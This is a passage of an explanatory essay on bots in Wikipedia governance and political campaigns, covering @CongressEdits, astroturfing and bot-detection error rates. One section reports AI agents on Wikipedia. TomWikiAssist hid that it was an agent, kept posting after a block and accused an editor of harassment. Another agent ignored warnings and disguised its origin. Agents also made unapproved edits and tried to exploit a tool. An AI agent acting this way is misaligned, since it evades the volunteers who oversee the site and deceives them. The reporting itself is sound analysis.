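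Geiger and Halfaker are long-standing Wikipedia editors, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they were not neutral about how well the site governs its bots. But they published their data and code, and their explanation of the reverts is convincing. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the disagreement to language-link bots, and thought it had ended when Wikidata took over. The fights that remain are mostly accidents, though some go unnoticed for a long time. Two bots with different rules for formatting a link undid each other's work for more than two years before somebody noticed and the developer changed the code. In the contests Leonard described in the 1990s, by contrast, the programmers wanted opposite things, and no committee could make either side stop.

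### A bot that watched Congress

Bots can also expose what humans are doing on Wikipedia. At the time, Wikipedia published the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. In July 2014 Ed Summers, a software developer at the Library of Congress, used a list of IP addresses belonging to the US Congress to build @CongressEdits, a bot that tweeted whenever somebody edited Wikipedia from one of them. It would not have caught Qworty, because his registered account hid his IP address from the public.

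The Wikipedian's *What Happened to CongressEdits?* traces the bot's rise and fall. It gained more than 60,000 followers, and journalists used it to find stories, including one about edits that softened Wikipedia's description of a Senate report on CIA torture. Wales suspected that it also encouraged pranksters by giving them an audience. Daniel Schuman, of the transparency group Demand Progress, thought its main value was deterring people from editing pages in which they had a stake. Both effects are hard to measure, especially deterrence, because edits that people decide not to make leave no record.

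In late September 2018, during the fight over Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination, someone using a congressional IP address added the phone numbers and home addresses of Republican senators to Wikipedia. @CongressEdits automatically tweeted the edits. Twitter suspended the account for publishing personal information, then restored it after Summers appealed. When the same thing happened again, Twitter suspended it permanently. Police arrested a former Democratic staffer within days. Summers offered to add a filter to block anything resembling a phone number or email address, but Twitter refused to reinstate the account. The bot had worked as designed, but its design let anyone inside the Capitol broadcast to its followers.

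### TomWikiAssist and the rules on AI agents

Approved bots mostly do narrow, repetitive jobs, but an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, can write whole articles. In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia's coverage of AI safety and forecasting, and created several articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March. The account disclosed only then that it was an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's language model.

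One editor posted text designed to make Claude-based systems stop, and another blocked the account. The agent stopped posting, but less than a week later, when the editor who had blocked it asked what it had been for, it posted a long answer that named its supposed operator. A second attempt to stop it failed, apparently because the operator had since changed the code. The account then posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and lost the right to edit even its own talk page. A blog post about the affair later appeared on another site.

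The complaint and the blog post made the agent look independent, but Gizmodo noted that its operator later said he "might have suggested" writing about the experience. It is therefore hard to tell how much the agent did on its own initiative. Editors also blocked a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which they had reported on 19 March. It had ignored warnings and used residential internet connections that disguised its origin.

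Editors had been debating since February whether their rules covered such accounts. Some thought the existing ban on "bot-like editing" was enough. Others replied that the ban was aimed at fast, high-volume editing, whereas an agent can work at a human pace. Later in March they adopted a broader guideline. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the old version only stopped people from using language models to write new articles from scratch. The new one also bans adding model-generated text to existing articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The guideline applies whether a person or an agent posts the text. Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* that Wales took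 a similar position in June, telling the news agency AFP that AI was not reliable enough to edit articles directly.

The rules are harder to enforce against an agent whose operator never comes forward. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that agents it believed were operated by OpenAI had made unapproved edits to its wikis. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the edits were not on pages that general readers see. The foundation also said the agents had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and had generated heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. An approved bot's operator has to answer questions before the bot edits any articles, but in this case the foundation had to investigate afterwards to work out who the operator was.

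## Bots in political campaigns

Leonard does not appear to have written about bots in politics. The closest title on his Salon author page, *Andrew Leonard*, is "No, Twitter will not topple a crazy North Korean dictator". Political bots were already in the news when he wrote his column on Twitter bots in June 2014. A month earlier, New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2014) reported that researchers had found Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party used tens of thousands of bots in the 2012 elections to push its messages onto Twitter's list of top trends.

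### What researchers took from the book

Academics who study political bots cite Leonard's 1997 book. Samuel Woolley's survey of the research, *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020), draws on it for the early history of bots and for the point that they let people do online work on a much larger scale. Gorwa and Guilbeault use it mainly as an example of how confused the term "bot" already was.

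Guilbeault (2016) makes more use of the book in *Growing Bot Security*. He credits Leonard with predicting that bots would evolve, and uses the book's ecological imagery to argue that bots succeed on social networks because of their habitat rather than their intelligence. A profile page means a bot doesn't have to imitate body language, a high follower count makes it look trustworthy, and a "like" button lets it respond without writing anything. Leonard made a similar complaint in 2014 about an environment where stupid robots can rule, but Guilbeault blames the design of the platforms more than their users. He takes the metaphor too far when he writes that social bots "evolve behaviors independent of their designers", although he says earlier in the article that designers mostly give them basic scripts.

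The book appeared nine years before Twitter, so it could not cover follower counts or trending lists, which political bots often try to distort. Woolley (2016), in *Automating power*, compiled a dataset of political bot use from news reports around the world. Politicians, militaries and government contractors were using bots to inflate follower counts, or to flood the conversation with spam while activists were trying to organise. Because the dataset includes only what journalists noticed, it shows the range of uses better than how common they were.

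It can also be unclear who bought the bots. In July 2012 Mitt Romney, then running for president, gained 141,000 Twitter followers in two days. According to Science News, two researchers found that nearly 27% of the new followers had at most one follower of their own, compared with about 10% for accounts of similar size. The new followers were probably fake, and some observers suspected somebody had bought them to make Romney look like a buffoon.

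Bots can also target trending lists. Guilbeault describes "smoke screening", in which bots post a political hashtag (a label that groups tweets on one topic) thousands of times alongside distracting material about food or tourism. People can also manipulate the lists without bots. *Trend Alert* (Jakesch, 2021) describes an organisation that directed people to post chosen messages during an Indian general election. At least some of them genuinely supported the cause, which makes the campaign hard to classify as astroturfing. Twitter's rules banned "artificial" amplification but allowed people to coordinate in support of a cause, without clearly distinguishing the two.

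### Nine accounts in Massachusetts

An early American case shows how few accounts an operator needs. On 15 January 2010, four days before Massachusetts voted to fill Ted Kennedy's old Senate seat, someone set up a website attacking the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley. The site used recordings of her out of context to claim falsely that she opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms. The same day, nine Twitter accounts with names like CoakleyAgainstU appeared within about 15 minutes of one another.

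Metaxas and Mustafaraj discovered the operation because they happened to be collecting every tweet that named either candidate (*From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes*, 2010). They later explained how it worked in *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (Mustafaraj and Metaxas, 2017). New accounts have no followers to read their posts, so the operator sent each tweet as a reply to a particular user who was already interested in the race. About 96% of the recipients had tweeted about it in the few hours before the first reply went out. In 138 minutes, the accounts sent 929 tweets, each with a link to the website, to 573 people.

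Of those 573 people, 143 retweeted the message. Their followers received it from someone they had chosen to follow, not from an anonymous account created that day. Mustafaraj and Metaxas estimate the potential audience at 61,732. Twitter noticed the repetition and suspended all nine accounts, but in 2010 suspending an account did not remove other users' retweets of its messages.

The message could also reach the public through Google. In December 2009 Google had started placing very recent tweets near the top of its search results, so people who repeated a message often enough could keep it there. Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues (2010) say in *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* that the retweets took the link to the top of the results for "martha coakley". Accounts that were not bots also exploited this feature. Mustafaraj and Metaxas reproduce a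 page of Google results from 12 January, three days before the nine accounts existed, that shows tweets attacking Coakley.

Ratkiewicz and colleagues distinguish this sort of campaign from ordinary spam because an astroturfer wants people to think that many others already agree, while a spammer wants them to click a link. People are more likely to believe a message that seems to come from several independent sources or from somebody they know. Once real users begin passing it on, a filter that looks for suspicious accounts will miss most of the spread. The team therefore built a system called Truthy to examine how messages travelled. Its finds included two accounts, @PeaceKaren_25, which posted more than 10,000 tweets in a few months, nearly all favourable to Republican candidates, and @HopeMarie_25, which did nothing but retweet them.

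The Massachusetts operation was small, though. Science News reports that the link appeared in 1,112 of the more than 234,000 tweets collected, under half of one per cent, and the nine accounts seem to have posted most of those. The figure of 61,732 is the number of followers the retweeters had, not the number of people who read the message. Not everyone who retweeted the message believed it. The journalist John Carney passed it on with the comment "Wow! Political Tweetbots!"

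Metaxas and Mustafaraj could not tie the tweets to any individual. Long after the vote, they traced the site's registration to a Republican-leaning group in Iowa called the American Future Fund.

### The 400,000 bots of 2016

The best-known count of political bots comes from a study that Emilio Ferrara and Alessandro Bessi published shortly before the 2016 US presidential election. According to Ferrara's *Bots, elections, and social media*, they used 23 search terms about the candidates and debates to collect 20.7 million tweets by nearly 2.8 million users between 16 September and 21 October. They ran the bot detector Botometer on the 50,000 most active accounts and treated any account scoring above 0.5 as a bot. They classified 7,183 accounts, which had posted 2.33 million tweets, as bots and left another 2,654 undecided.

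The figures that became famous were much larger, at about 400,000 bots and 3.8 million tweets, or nearly a fifth of the conversation. Both are extrapolations from the 50,000 accounts that the team tested. Flagged accounts made up 14.4% of those, and 14.4% of all 2.78 million users is about 400,000. They had also posted 18.5% of the tested accounts' tweets, and 18.5% of all 20.7 million tweets is 3.8 million. Both estimates depend on bots being as common among the other 98% of users as among the busiest 2%, which seems unlikely because bots tend to post far more than people do. The accounts that were actually flagged wrote about 11% of all the tweets.

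Even the count of 7,183 depends on how often the detector mistakes a person for a bot. If 2,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the humans will flag 1,800 bots and 4,900 people. The reported total will be 6,700, more than three times the true number, and nearly three quarters of the supposed bots will be human. A 5% error rate produces this many false positives because almost all the accounts are human.

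The same reasoning can be reversed to estimate the number of bots from the 2016 figures. If a detector flags *F* accounts out of *N*, including a share *s* of the bots and a share *f* of the humans, the true number of bots is (*F* − *fN*) / (*s* − *f*). The table assumes that Botometer caught 90% of the bots. The error rates are illustrative, and the last column repeats the study's extrapolation.

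| Humans wrongly flagged | Real bots among the 50,000 | Extrapolated to all users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 7,500 | about 420,000 |
| 5% | about 5,500 | about 310,000 |
| 10% | about 2,700 | about 150,000 |

At 1%, the published count is slightly too low because the detector misses more bots than it falsely identifies. At 10%, the count is more than two and a half times the true number.

Nobody knows the true error rates because of what Gorwa and Guilbeault call the "ground truth" problem. Researchers train and test detectors on accounts that people have labelled by hand, but people are not very good at recognising bots. Language models probably make this worse. In a study by Dawkins and colleagues, participants did little better than chance at telling a specially trained model's tweets from real ones. Someone labelling a whole account has more evidence than a single tweet, but the text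 itself may no longer help much.

Detectors also struggle with accounts that are partly automated. In the 2017 British general election, some people volunteered their real profiles to be automated for political purposes. Paid "clickworkers", who like and share posts by hand, behave enough like ordinary users to get past detection software.

An alternative, used in *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025), is to look for accounts that act together, whether or not software runs them. One cluster in the study contained 424 accounts that favoured the Republicans, and their most-shared posts included claims of election fraud. But the study also found accounts openly soliciting replies and retweets to help Taylor Swift win a music award. Coordination alone is therefore weak evidence of deception and even weaker evidence of bots.

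### Kazemi's objections

In *The bot scare*, an essay written in 2018, the bot maker Darius Kazemi attacked the way journalists used bot counts (Kazemi, 2019). He criticizes cruder tools than the Bessi and Ferrara study used, and doesn't discuss that study. His first example is a tool that a Portland newspaper, Willamette Week, used to report that 63% of the Twitter followers of Oregon's governor, Kate Brown, were fake. Kazemi applied the same standard to the newspaper's own account and got 42%. He explains that people who sell fake followers make the accounts follow local politicians and news outlets so that they look like plausible locals. A politician can thus collect thousands of fake followers without buying any or being the target of a campaign. Portland's mayor cited the newspaper's article when he asked the US Department of Justice to investigate foreign interference.

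Kazemi's other main target is Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that purportedly tracked Russian influence on Twitter by following 600 accounts. The organisation behind it did not name the accounts or say how many were bots. Some represented the Russian state, others were pro-Russian, and the rest boosted those two groups. News reports regularly attributed the results to "Russian bots". In April 2018 the organisation's communications director objected that bots were only a small part of what it monitored, but Kazemi wrote in December 2019 that news outlets such as NBC News were still misusing the dashboard.

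These criticisms are convincing, but Kazemi's conclusion that political bots are "drops of water in the ocean" goes further than his evidence, since he offers no count. Twitter's figures suggest a larger problem. The company said in 2017 that it was detecting an average of 130,000 accounts a day trying to manipulate trending topics, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Scrutiny over fake accounts turns from Facebook to Twitter*. It also put spam accounts at under 5% of its 328 million monthly users, which could mean as many as 16 million accounts.

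Loose use of the word "bot" also harms real people. Critics of David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting who became an activist, called him a "paid bot". Gorwa and Guilbeault warn that governments have begun to dismiss dissidents in the same way.

### Did they change votes?

Arguments about political bots often fail to distinguish four claims: that the bots existed, that they posted a lot, that people saw their posts, and that they changed votes. The Massachusetts case is good evidence that the bots existed, because Twitter identified the tweets as automated.

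The 2016 study is reasonable evidence that bots posted a lot, even allowing for error, but it is less clear which side they helped more. *Bots and Computational Propaganda* cites a separate estimate that bots supporting Donald Trump outnumbered those supporting Hillary Clinton by five to one just before the vote. Among the accounts whose loyalties Bessi and Ferrara could identify, the ratio was about three to one, with 1,867 bots for Trump and 590 for Clinton. But their sample also contained far more human Trump supporters, so the proportions of bots were much closer, at 11% of the accounts supporting Trump and 8% of those supporting Clinton.

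People saw some of the bots' posts. Ferrara reports that in 2016 humans retweeted bots about as often as they retweeted other humans. Bossetta (2018) tested whether people would respond to such posts before that year's midterm elections, using a fake news account that automatically sent 138 Twitter users customised tweets containing a link. One in five clicked it before Twitter restricted the account. In the "MacronLeaks" campaign against Emmanuel Macron during the 2017 French election, Ferrara found that bursts of bot activity often came slightly before bursts of human activity. He suggests that bots can set off a cascade, though bots and humans could both have been reacting to the same leak.

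The total audience is much harder to measure, partly because bots distort the measurements. Facebook at first said that a few million people had seen advertisements from apparently Russian-linked pages during the 2016 campaign. An outside researcher used Facebook's advertising tools to estimate that people had seen the pages' posts more than a hundred million times. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, other researchers replied that automated accounts might have generated some of those views and that outsiders had no way to check.

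The evidence is weakest for the claim that bots changed votes. *Bots and Computational Propaganda* concludes that research demonstrating large offline effects "remains slim", and cites studies in which online disinformation, automated or not, had little effect on people's understanding of politics. It also reports an experiment in which exposure to Twitter bots with opposing views made participants more polarised, though it seems to credit the result to the wrong paper. If that result holds, bots can affect attitudes, but by pushing people away from the views they post. People whose attitudes change may also still vote the same way. Coakley lost to Scott Brown, who overtook her in the last days of the campaign, but Science News said it was impossible to tell whether the Twitter attack had contributed. It suggested that such tactics might matter most in smaller races, where voters know less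 about the candidates.

Most of this evidence predates bots that can hold a conversation. In 2016 people replied to bots much less than to other humans, which Ferrara tentatively attributed to the bots being too crude to sustain an exchange. By 2019 he was warning that models such as GPT-2 could write convincing short posts. The models that Jones and Bergen tested in 2026 could pass for human through 15 minutes of questioning, so political bots need no longer be limited by crude conversation. Language-model bots may also influence what people believe. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, the 2025 experiment in which participants tended to follow an accurate bot, found that such bots can make a group's beliefs more accurate. An operator could try the same approach with false information to mislead people.
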